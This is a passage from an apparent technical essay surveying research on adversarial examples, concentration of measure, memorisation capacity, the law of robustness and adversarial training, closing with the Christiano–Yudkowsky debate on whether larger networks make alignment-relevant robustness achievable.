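Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST by looking for a set of errors that was small and far from most digits. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and placed a flat boundary across it, with 1% of the training images on the far side. The set beyond the boundary also contained about 1% of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to the set was 6.59. They also trained an ordinary network, which had a lower error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only about 1.3 away on average. The network's errors were therefore about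 five times closer than they had to be, given the geometry of the digits.

On a sphere, the direction of such a boundary makes no difference, because the points are spread equally in all directions. The digits vary a lot along a few directions and very little along many others. When Gilmer and colleagues placed a boundary across one of the directions with little variation, the region beyond it contained only 0.01% of digits, yet the average distance from a digit to that region was just 0.084.

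The digit results are also an exception to the rule that only a lower error rate can increase the distance to the nearest mistake. A network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks had an error rate of 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but an estimated distance of 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, but believed the improvement was real.

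*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of test into a general method. A model's adversarial error is the probability of its error set after the set is widened to include every input within the allowed change. It can't be lower than the smallest probability that any set with the same starting probability could have after the same widening. Researchers can estimate this minimum by searching for sets that grow very little. The widened probability of each set they find is an upper limit on the adversarial error that the geometry can force.

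Mahloujifar and colleagues built their sets from boxes around dense groups of images. Prescott and colleagues later got much better results with flat boundaries. On artificial data, where the theoretical minimum is known to be 84.13%, their best set grew from 50% to 84.18%. The table compares the constructed sets with Madry's networks. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 (about 0.03) for the photographs.

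| Data | Source of the errors | Error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network trained to resist attacks | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Set found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| MNIST | Set found by Prescott and colleagues | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network trained to resist attacks | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Set found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 29.2% |
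| CIFAR-10 | Set found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The later search found a set of about the same size whose adversarial error is only a sixth of the digit network's, so the network no longer looks close to the limit of what is possible, as it did after the earlier search. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these image collections. That seems right, at least for changes of these sizes. The result also weakens Dohmatob's suggestion that digits might concentrate too, which was based on a digit network's accuracy falling sharply once the allowed change passed a threshold.

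Both teams show that the geometry of the data allows much more robust models at the same test error. They do not show that anyone can train a network with such an error set, because they defined their sets directly and did not look for a classifier that makes those errors. The remaining vulnerability must come from what networks learn, such as patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter.

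### Errors under random noise

The sphere argument does apply to random noise added to photographs, because the noise concentrates even where the photographs do not. Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers moves it by almost exactly σ√3,072, which is about 5.5 for σ = 0.1. The noisy copies of one photograph therefore lie close to a sphere around it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect mistakes on noisy images with adversarial examples.

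If the decision boundary near the photograph is flat, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), where μ is the error rate among the noisy copies. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, less than a twentieth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. By an isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error, whatever the model and even if the boundary is not flat. There is no such theorem for clean photographs, so the flat boundary is an assumption that needs to be checked.

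Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most results were close to the prediction. The network trained to resist attacks differed most from it, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

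A picture of a panda shows the limits of the prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle, and that rate predicts an error at a distance of about 0.25. A search for an image labelled a miniature poodle found one at 0.19, but a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. MNIST was again an exception, since Madry's digit network had become more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes without improving on noisy images.

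Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how rarely random changes fool networks that are easy to attack. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of the vulnerable images. When the changes were limited to twice the size of the successful attack, only 0.17% of these images were misclassified at least once. That share rose to 2.6% with a limit of five times the attack's size, and to 41% with a limit of ten times.

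The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look, because random noise reveals a nearby error only when the noise is much larger than the distance to that error. Sutton and colleagues proved that, if the boundary is flat and at distance d, a random change of size up to s crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − d²/s²)^(n/2). In 3,072 dimensions, this bound is about one in ten million when s is ten times d, and about 3% when s is 24 times d, the ratio in Ford and colleagues' example. When s is ten times d, the bound implies that at most 0.02% of images would fail in 2,000 tries, but 41% did. Either the boundaries were not flat, or the attack missed closer errors.

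Ford and colleagues found that training with noisy images made networks moderately harder to attack, whereas Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Such training does not eliminate errors on noisy images. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

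## How much capacity it takes to fit every training example

Fitting every example in a training set, as Ford and colleagues' network very nearly did, is easier than avoiding errors on all possible inputs, because the set is finite. A program could reach zero training error on CIFAR-10 by storing all 50,000 training photographs with their labels and looking up the answers, but it could not classify new photographs. The size of the smallest network that can fit every training example depends on N, the number of examples, and on how many of the labels follow from a rule.

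### From one parameter per example to far fewer

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, trace the question back to Baum. He showed in 1988 that a network with about N/d units in one hidden layer can fit any assignment of two labels to N points in d dimensions, as long as the points have no special alignments. Each unit has d weights, so the network has about one parameter per example.

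Zhang and colleagues constructed a network with 2N + d weights that can fit any labels on N distinct inputs of dimension d. The network turns each input into a single number, using a weighted sum that gives no two inputs the same value. The thresholds of its N ReLUs are set so that the lowest input activates only the first unit, the next input activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can then be set in order, each one correcting the answer for its own input without changing the answers for lower inputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained.

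Without assumptions about the inputs, the number of parameters cannot fall much further. Sontag proved in 1997 that no standard network with fewer than (N − 1)/2 parameters can fit every labelling of every set of N points. Inputs that nearly coincide are one source of difficulty. Siegel (2023) proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the number of parameters must also grow in proportion to N if the smallest distance between two points may shrink exponentially with N.

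Digital photographs cannot be that close together, because their pixel values are whole numbers. In *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) used this kind of separation to show that a network can fit every example with less than one parameter per example. They assume a limit on the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between examples. Only the logarithm of that ratio affects the size of the network, and for ImageNet the ratio is below about 130,000. Under this condition, the number of parameters grows as N^(2/3) for N examples. They calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to assign a million ImageNet photographs to 1,000 categories without a mistake.

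Vardi and colleagues reduced the growth in parameters to about √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many examples need only about ten times as many parameters. Their network is 12 units wide and has roughly √N layers. The first layers project the inputs onto a line, far enough apart for each to have its own whole number. The construction divides the line into about √N intervals with about √N examples each. For each interval, it joins the examples' whole numbers into one very long number and their labels into another. The remaining layers find the interval that contains the input, read through the first long number until an entry matches the input's whole number, and output the corresponding label.

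This saving requires depth and high-precision weights as well as separated inputs. A network limited to L layers needs about N/L parameters. The long numbers have roughly √N binary digits each. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with N^(1−ε) parameters that can fit every labelling needs weights of about N^ε bits, so the total number of bits stays near N. For 50,000 examples, each weight would need hundreds of bits, while ordinary networks use 16 or 32. The formula also leaves out the weights needed to read the input. The square root of 50,000 is only about 224, but a network needs 3,072 weights just to take in every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph. It is an open question whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

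Later work has mostly refined these limits. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, showed that, under similar assumptions, a network can be wider and shallower or narrower and deeper, as long as the product of its width and depth stays near √N. The wider, shallower networks have more parameters. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, confirmed that an exact fit takes on the order of √N parameters, though a fit that also withstands sizeable changes to the inputs takes more.

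### What the last errors cost in bits

Bits are a better unit than parameters for comparing the capacity needed for zero error and for low error, because a few very precise weights can replace many coarse ones. Suppose a fair coin decides the label of each of N examples, so that there are 2^N possible labellings. A model whose parameters occupy B bits has at most 2^B different settings, and each setting gives one set of answers. To be able to fit every possible labelling exactly, the model therefore needs at least N bits.

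Now allow a share e of the answers to be wrong. Each setting then covers all the labellings that differ from its answers in at most eN places. There are about 2^(N·H(e)) of these, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a yes-or-no event of probability e is. The settings need to cover all 2^N labellings between them, so the model needs at least N(1 − H(e)) bits. For K equally likely categories, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, use the general formula, log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1) bits per example. The table applies it to 50,000 random labels.

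| Training error allowed | Two categories | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| 1% | 46,000 bits (92%) | 160,000 bits (97%) |
| 10% | 27,000 bits (53%) | 127,000 bits (76%) |

Tolerating a few errors saves little capacity here, even in the best case, which the table shows. A model that stored 80% of the coin-flip labels and guessed the rest would also have an error of about 10%, but it would use 80% of the bits instead of 53%. Reaching 53% requires an efficient code that spreads the errors over all the examples, and training a network is not guaranteed to produce one.

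If a simple rule determines the labels and someone then flips a share η of them at random, a model that contains only the rule has a training error of η and stores nothing about individual examples. To reach zero error, it must also record which labels were flipped, which takes about N·H(η) bits, where N is the number of examples and H is the binary entropy function. With 50,000 examples, that is about 4,000 bits if 1% of the labels are flipped and about 23,000 if 10% are. If the rule itself took 1,000 bits, fitting every label at 1% noise would take about five times as much storage as the rule alone, which already has only 1% error.

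Removing the last 1% of error takes the same 4,000 bits whether the labels are random or follow a rule. With random labels, this adds 9% to an already large total. When most examples follow a simple rule and a few do not, it can be most of the capacity needed for zero error.

The last corrections also take the most capacity. In the example with 500 flipped labels, reducing the training error from 1% to 0.5% takes at least 1,800 bits, and going from 0.5% to zero takes another 2,300. Each step corrects 250 labels, but the second takes more bits because it has to identify exactly the 250 that remain, while the first can correct any 250 of the 500.

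### Room to spare in image classifiers

For the photograph classifier, recording the 500 wrong labels takes about 5,600 bits, because the record must also specify which of nine wrong categories each one has. Networks can memorise much more than this. Zhang and colleagues trained one to memorise 50,000 random labels, which contain 166,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of the network's parameters. Standard image networks in their experiments fitted CIFAR-10 exactly, whatever share of the labels was random.

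Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, directly measured how many training images a network can fit. They trained a network on a small set of images and, each time it fitted them all, started again with a larger set until it failed. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping training too soon. With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters. With the true labels, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters, as one would expect if they learned a rule that predicts most of the labels.

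Requiring the network to fit 98% of the training images instead of 100% made no significant difference to their results. For random labels, this agrees with the bit count, by which the lower requirement should reduce the capacity needed by only about 6% with ten categories. For true labels, the bit count can't be used to firmly predict the saving, which depends on how many images are exceptions to the rule the network has learned. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fitting the last 2% always takes a much larger network.

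Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that how hard labels are to fit depends on more than the information they contain. When they merged the categories of an image collection into fewer, larger ones, random labels became harder to fit, even though each label contained fewer bits. They suggest that with few categories, a network has to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike, which goes against its tendency to group similar images together.

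Image classifiers thus usually have enough capacity to fit every training example exactly, even those with wrong labels, but they are still easy to fool. Too little capacity for an exact fit can explain why a narrow quadratic network makes errors on the spheres, but it cannot by itself explain why ordinary image networks are brittle. Those image networks may still have too little capacity for a smooth fit.

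### How many facts a language model can hold

Large language models, which learn to predict text, are in a different position because their training sets are enormous. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much these models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Random sequences contain no patterns, so anything the model predicts better than chance must come from memory. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the training set grew, the amount they stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so training made little use of the extra digits, unlike the √N constructions, which use very precise weights.

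In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer, the standard design for language models, that could learn every fact in a list without error. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the answer drawn at random. The lists contained 45 to 49,920 facts. For lists of 1,560 facts or more, the smallest successful models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

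Counting all parameters, their models grew roughly in proportion to the information the models stored. Their main claim is that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but this leaves out most of the model's parameters. A transformer also has a table with a row of numbers for each name it can process, and in these experiments every new entity added a row. For the longest list, the table held 99% of all parameters. The 2026 paper *MLPs are Hebbians* proves a compatible result, that a transformer block can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. The information in F facts grows at the same rate if each fact has about F possible answers.

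The size needed for an exact fit also depends on how well training works. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only two training settings, as earlier studies had done, the required width grew roughly as N^(3/4) instead of logarithmically. Facts with a pattern, such as "A is a sibling of B" together with "B is a sibling of A", needed smaller models than random facts, but only after full tuning.

Training time can limit how many examples a model fits before its capacity does. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter for small two-layer transformers on random labels. The number of passes through the data needed to fit 99% of the labels grew exponentially with the share of this capacity the labels filled. Their formula gives about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half.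 The three estimates of bits per parameter come from different designs, data and definitions of success, so they are best read as a range of roughly one to four.

Even by the highest estimate, a model could not store a modern training set word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token, whereas each random token in their experiments contained 11 bits. Such a model has to get nearly all its predictions from general patterns. The same beginning can also lead to different continuations, so no model that predicts each token from the preceding ones could get every token right.

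Isolated facts take less room than full text. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates that the founding year of an institution contains about 9 bits, since it could be any of some 500 years. At that size, 29 billion bits would hold about 3 billion founding years if the model stored nothing else. But the same parameters also have to encode grammar, reasoning and common knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count.

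Tests of real models suggest that covering the rarest facts takes by far the most parameters. Li put questions of varying obscurity to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about the same number of percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning now needs far fewer parameters than it once did. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues suspect that longer training and better tuning would improve on the results behind that estimate.

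A model can get facts from its training wrong if they exceed its available memory. Wang and colleagues showed this by teaching an existing 8-billion-parameter model random facts, each with ten possible answers, while training only a small add-on. As the number of facts grew, the model's error on the training facts rose towards the 90% expected from guessing. It took more facts for the error to rise when the add-on was larger or when the facts followed from one another.

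Their formula also shows that minimizing average error and recalling facts reliably can require using memory differently. With 160 bits, a model can store about 48 such facts perfectly. If it has seen 500 facts and guesses the other 452, its error is about 81%. The best possible code for all 500 lowers the error to 65%, but spreads the mistakes over the whole list, so any fact may be wrong. Someone who needs certain facts to be right may therefore do better by giving the model fewer facts to store. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which removing some of the training data made better use of a model's limited memory.

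## How much more capacity a smooth or robust fit takes

An image classifier with enough parameters to reproduce every training label may still have too few to fit them smoothly. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" whenever its output is positive. If the output for a photograph is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 4, no change to the photograph smaller than 1/4 can alter the label.

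Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on L that they call a universal law of robustness. It applies to a model with p parameters trained on N examples of d numbers each. The noise level σ² is the mean squared error that remains even if a model predicts the average label for every input. If the model's mean squared error on its training set is σ² − ε or less, then with high probability

L ≥ (ε/σ)√(Nd/p),

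apart from a constant and logarithmic factors. A model with a given L therefore needs at least about (ε/σ)²Nd/L² parameters. When much of the labelling is noise and the fit is exact, a smooth fit takes on the order of Nd parameters. That is d times the usual rule of one parameter per example.

### Why fitting noise makes a small model steep

The proof uses concentration of measure, the same effect that puts most of a high-dimensional sphere near its equator. When d is large, a smooth function of d coordinates with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at most inputs, and typically differs from its average by about L/√d.

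Suppose a fair coin flip sets each label to +1 or −1, and consider one function chosen before anyone draws the data. It can't be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another, so it takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, it has to take that rare value on roughly N/2 of the N examples, which has probability at most exp(−Nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

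Training, however, chooses the function after seeing the data. If the p parameters are bounded, rounding each to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most their number times the probability that a given one fits, or exp(p − Nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless L is at least about √(Nd/p).

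For an inexact fit, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and a noise part zᵢ. They show that a model can reach an error of σ² − ε only if its outputs correlate with the noise, with an average f(xᵢ)zᵢ of at least ε/4. For a function chosen in advance, chance produces a correlation of only about Lσ/√(Nd). Unless L is large, ε/4 is far larger than this, and counting the functions as before gives the law.

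Besides label noise, the theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function of the inputs concentrates as described above. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over spheres or cubes satisfy this assumption, as do mixtures of a limited number of them, such as one for each category of image.

The law also requires that the parameters be bounded and that small changes to them have limited effects on the output. Otherwise one number with enough digits could index a list of nearly all smooth functions, and the number of parameters would not limit what the model could represent. Training a large network and then a small one to imitate it does not avoid the law, because the large network's size enters the bound only through a logarithm.

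### How the error target changes the bound

The law depends on the error target through the factor ε/σ. In a two-category version of the photograph classifier, with labels +1 and −1, flipping 1% of the labels at random gives a noise level of 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0396. If the model outputs +1 or −1 for every training photograph, its mean squared error is four times its training error.

With N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, Nd is about 154 million. The table gives the lower limit on L for a network with 1.65 million parameters, the size that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The calculation sets the unknown constant to 1 and leaves out logarithms.

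| Training error | ε | ε/σ | Lower limit on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0396 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.0196 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.9% | 0.0036 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1% | below zero | – | none |

Stopping halfway to an exact fit halves the lower limit on steepness and cuts the number of parameters needed for a given smoothness to about a quarter. The law no longer applies at a training error of 1%.

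The lower limit on L for an exact fit also depends strongly on the noise rate, rising from 1.9 at 1% noise to 5.8 at 10% and 9.6 if all the labels are random. The law assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1, which puts two random inputs about 1.41 apart. Any function that is +1 at one input and −1 at the other has an L of at least 1.41. A limit of 1.9 is therefore hardly a constraint, and the law gives little reason to expect a network of this size to be steep if only 1% of its labels are wrong.

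These figures show how the bound scales but are not thresholds for a real network. With its stated constants, the formal theorem would apply to an exact fit at 1% noise, with 95% confidence, only from about 32 million examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled, so real noise rates are probably closer to the low end of this range.

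The choice of d matters even more. Photographs don't vary freely in 3,072 directions, since neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations of pixels look like static. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension were 30, Nd would fall from 154 million to 1.5 million, and the lower limit for the network in the table would be about a tenth as high, too low to constrain it even with random labels. Scale complicates the estimate, because a sphere of radius r behaves in the law as if it had d/r² dimensions.

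The same uncertainty affects their best-known suggestion, that robust models for ImageNet may not exist yet because networks are too small. They put the effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels and estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of 40 dimensions, which would require only about 560 million parameters for 14 million images, and some of those networks were already that large.

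### Steep functions need not be easy to fool

A model can have a high Lipschitz constant and still have a low adversarial error. The constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while adversarial error is a probability over typical inputs. If a model fit each wrong label with a spike so narrow that almost no photograph lay near it, its Lipschitz constant would be very large but its adversarial error would be close to zero. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data exactly even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, so it can be flat over nearly all of the input space.

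Smoothness doesn't guarantee a good classifier either. To show that their limit is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke build a function with a smooth bump at each training point, as high as the point's label. On inputs spread over a sphere, the bumps do not overlap. Storing the points and labels takes N(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10, and L stays at a moderate constant. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto p/N dimensions. This multiplies the distances between them by √(p/(Nd)), so the bumps have to be steeper by a factor of √(Nd/p), which matches the law. But this function is a lookup table whose output is zero away from the training points, so it doesn't help classify new photographs.

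Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, smoothness and robustness on new inputs "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* gives a short argument about it. Suppose a model fits noisy data exactly and an attacker may move each input by up to r. On the training set, the attacked squared error is at most L²r², because the output can't move by more than Lr. On new inputs, it is at least σ², because the noise in their labels is unpredictable. So the gap between the two errors is at least σ² − L²r².

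That gap is real, but it does not come from the attack. The limit is largest when r is zero, where it only restates that a model that memorises noise does worse on new data. The paper also derives two lower limits on L. The first applies to the whole class of smooth functions and is of order N^(1/d). The second applies to functions with small attacked error and also depends on r. The paper presents the second limit as a change in how L scales, but this limit weakens as r grows. Since the version with r = 0 covers the same functions, an attack radius adds no further constraint on L. Neither limit depends directly on the number of parameters.

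The N^(1/d) limit comes from Wu and colleagues, who dropped the assumption of isoperimetry. They proved that, for any distribution of inputs within a bounded space, L is at least of order ε√(N/p), without the factor √d. They also proved that L is at least of order εN^(1/d) for models of any size. This second limit arises because more points in a bounded space have to lie closer together. It has no practical effect in 3,072 dimensions, where 50,000 examples give an N^(1/d) of 1.004, but in 10 dimensions the same number of examples gives 2.95.

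Wu and colleagues think the first result suggests that about N parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. The result can't show this, because it is a lower limit that covers every distribution, including those where isoperimetry makes the stronger limit apply. Wu and colleagues also note that models with about a million parameters fit CIFAR-10 robustly in practice. That is far below 154 million, but close to Nd if d is taken to be an effective dimension of 20 or 30.

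### Making the neighbourhood of every example safe

Robust memorisation, as Kim and colleagues call it, is a more direct requirement than smoothness. The network must give the right answer at every point within some distance of each training example. They measure the difficulty by the robustness ratio ρ, which is that distance divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At ρ = 1, the balls of that radius around the two closest examples with different labels touch.

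Blind directions also limit narrow networks in a construction by Kim and colleagues, as they do on the two spheres. The construction places one example at the origin and d examples of the other category one unit away, one along each coordinate axis. If the first layer has only m units, the network has at least d − m blind directions, and at least one of the d examples is within √(m/d) of a point where the network gives the same output as at the origin. If the protected radius ρ is larger than √(m/d), that point is inside the example's protected ball, so the network must misclassify either that point or the origin. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units.

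The table applies their formulas to 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions. It gives only orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Robustness ratio | Parameters needed in the worst case | Parameters known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000007 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.0036 | 3,300 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

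At the smallest ratio, robust memorisation needs no more capacity than plain memorisation. But this holds only up to a ratio of 1/(5N√d), which in this example protects each photograph within a radius of less than a ten-millionth of half the distance between the two closest opposing examples. In the second row, the construction may still fail on an arbitrarily small share of each ball. At ratios large enough to matter, the capacity needed clearly rises, but the two columns are so far apart that the size of the increase is unknown.

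Some of that gap arises because Kim and colleagues count weights fixed at zero as parameters. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) count only the connections in use. They show that about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to protect every training example against changes of up to a quarter of the distance between two categories. For CIFAR-10 that is again about 154 million parameters, which is large but feasible on current hardware.

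### Why new inputs can be much harder

Protecting the training examples does not protect new ones. Li and colleagues constructed a task in which a network of manageable size can protect the training examples, but protecting new ones would take a network of exponential size. The inputs form a regular grid close to a flat surface. Each input lies very slightly above or below the surface, and its side determines its category. A flat boundary therefore separates the categories perfectly, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a moderate number of examples.

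An attacker only has to push each point onto the surface to erase the difference in height, so a robust classifier must tell the category from the position in the grid. If the categories follow no pattern, it has to memorise the whole grid. Ten positions along each of ten coordinates make ten billion grid points, and each further coordinate multiplies the number by ten. Li and colleagues prove that the required size still grows exponentially even if the network is allowed a small constant error rate, however short the attacker's moves are.

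They conjecture that this is why attacks fool networks much more often on new photographs than on training photographs. The theorem shows only that some tasks are this hard, so it doesn't establish the conjecture. On the two spheres, the one-parameter length test with a threshold of 1.15 stays correct under every move shorter than 0.15. To apply the exponential limit to photographs, one would have to show that their categories also become patternless when an attacker removes the easy clues.

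Li and colleagues also prove that low effective dimension greatly reduces the sufficient size. If the data lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, that size is exponential in roughly k instead of d, and in the worst case it cannot be much smaller. It need not be large when k is small. Their lower limit is of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), where s is the smallest difference between two images from different categories, measured at the pixel where they differ most. For MNIST, with d = 784 and k = 10, the limit would be about 5,700 if s were 0.02. But a classifier can withstand changes of 0.3 to every pixel, the usual limit for digits, only if s is at least 0.6. The formula then gives a number below one, so it doesn't restrict the model's size.

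### Network size in experiments

The main way to train a robust network is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017. For each image in a training batch, the procedure searches for the change, within a permitted limit, that most increases the network's loss. It moves the image in small steps along the gradient of the loss and, whenever a step exceeds the limit, moves it back to the nearest permitted image. It then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

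Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST in this way. Bubeck and Sellke read the results as showing that accuracy on attacked test digits jumped from about 10%, which is chance, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at three million. The jump suggests that a network needs a minimum size to learn anything robust, and the slow rise shows that extra capacity continues to help. Bubeck and Sellke cite several later studies in which larger networks also improved robustness more than they usually improve ordinary accuracy.

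They compare the jump with their law but call the exercise "highly speculative". With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, Nd is between one and ten million, much closer to the observed sizes than a rule of one parameter per example. But this estimate leaves out the factor ε/σ. They suggest setting the noise level to the share of digits that good models get wrong, a couple of percent. At 2%, the law would require only 20,000 to 200,000 parameters for an exact fit, so the agreement depends on which factors are included. The experiment also limited how much each pixel could change and measured accuracy on new digits, whereas the law concerns straight-line distance and the training set.

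Networks now have enough capacity to fit attacked training photographs. Li and colleagues cite work by Raghunathan and colleagues in which adversarial training reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. Yet the CIFAR-10 network trained by Madry's team misclassified 53% of new photographs under attack. This could be because the network was too small or because it had too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for some simple distributions, learning to resist changes to every coordinate takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the number of coordinates. Training for too long can also widen the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked new ones.

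### Christiano's guess and Yudkowsky's doubt

In 2018 the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether larger networks would solve this problem, in an exchange quoted in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Christiano's research agenda relied on machine learning that stays reliable under attack, which Yudkowsky named as one of his two critical points of disagreement. He expected gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned. These would be inputs that look typical but make the model fail, and a powerful enough intelligence could find them. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," he wrote, at least in any amount the universe could supply.

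Christiano replied that the smallest network that classifies all altered images correctly is probably larger than the smallest one that gets most images right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The first half of Christiano's guess has held up well. The two spheres, the worst-case limits on robust memorisation and the digit experiments all show that robustness or zero error takes more capacity than ordinary accuracy. The second half is less certain. Adversarial training on photographs has produced networks that are much harder to fool, but Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all existing methods still had a large error on new inputs under attack.

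Their exponential lower limit shows how both men could be right. In the grid task, a robust network does exist, as Christiano supposed, but it may be too large to build. For photographs, the evidence is more favourable to Christiano. The essay describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who adversarially trained image classifiers to withstand changes of up to 10 units of straight-line distance. They then searched for changes of up to 30 units that altered the classifiers' answers. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130 units. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of 30 units did not affect their answers. So people share some of these networks' remaining errors.

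The digit network of Madry and colleagues behaves similarly. Its accuracy stays high until the changes reach a distance of about 4, and changes that large tend to be meaningful, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4. Such results suggest, according to the essay, that better and perhaps more demanding methods can remove the squiggles, though it cautions that Madry's networks remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

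Size alone may also bring networks closer to human vision. One reader of the essay pointed to a vision model with about 22 billion parameters that relied on shape instead of texture in 87% of test cases, compared with 96% for people. The same reader added that such models still have adversarial examples, though these look less strange. Another reader doubted that scale was the cause, since developers had also changed training and design.

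The most serious objection from the essay's readers is that adversarial training requires a list of permitted changes to an input and the assumption that none of them alters the correct label. For photographs, a small limit on how much each pixel can change provides both. But Yudkowsky was concerned about a powerful optimiser searching for any input that a model misjudges, such as a harmful plan that the model rates as good. We can't tell whether such a plan is good from its distance to a labelled example, and extra capacity doesn't supply the missing labels.

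## What happens when a model is made to fit wrong labels

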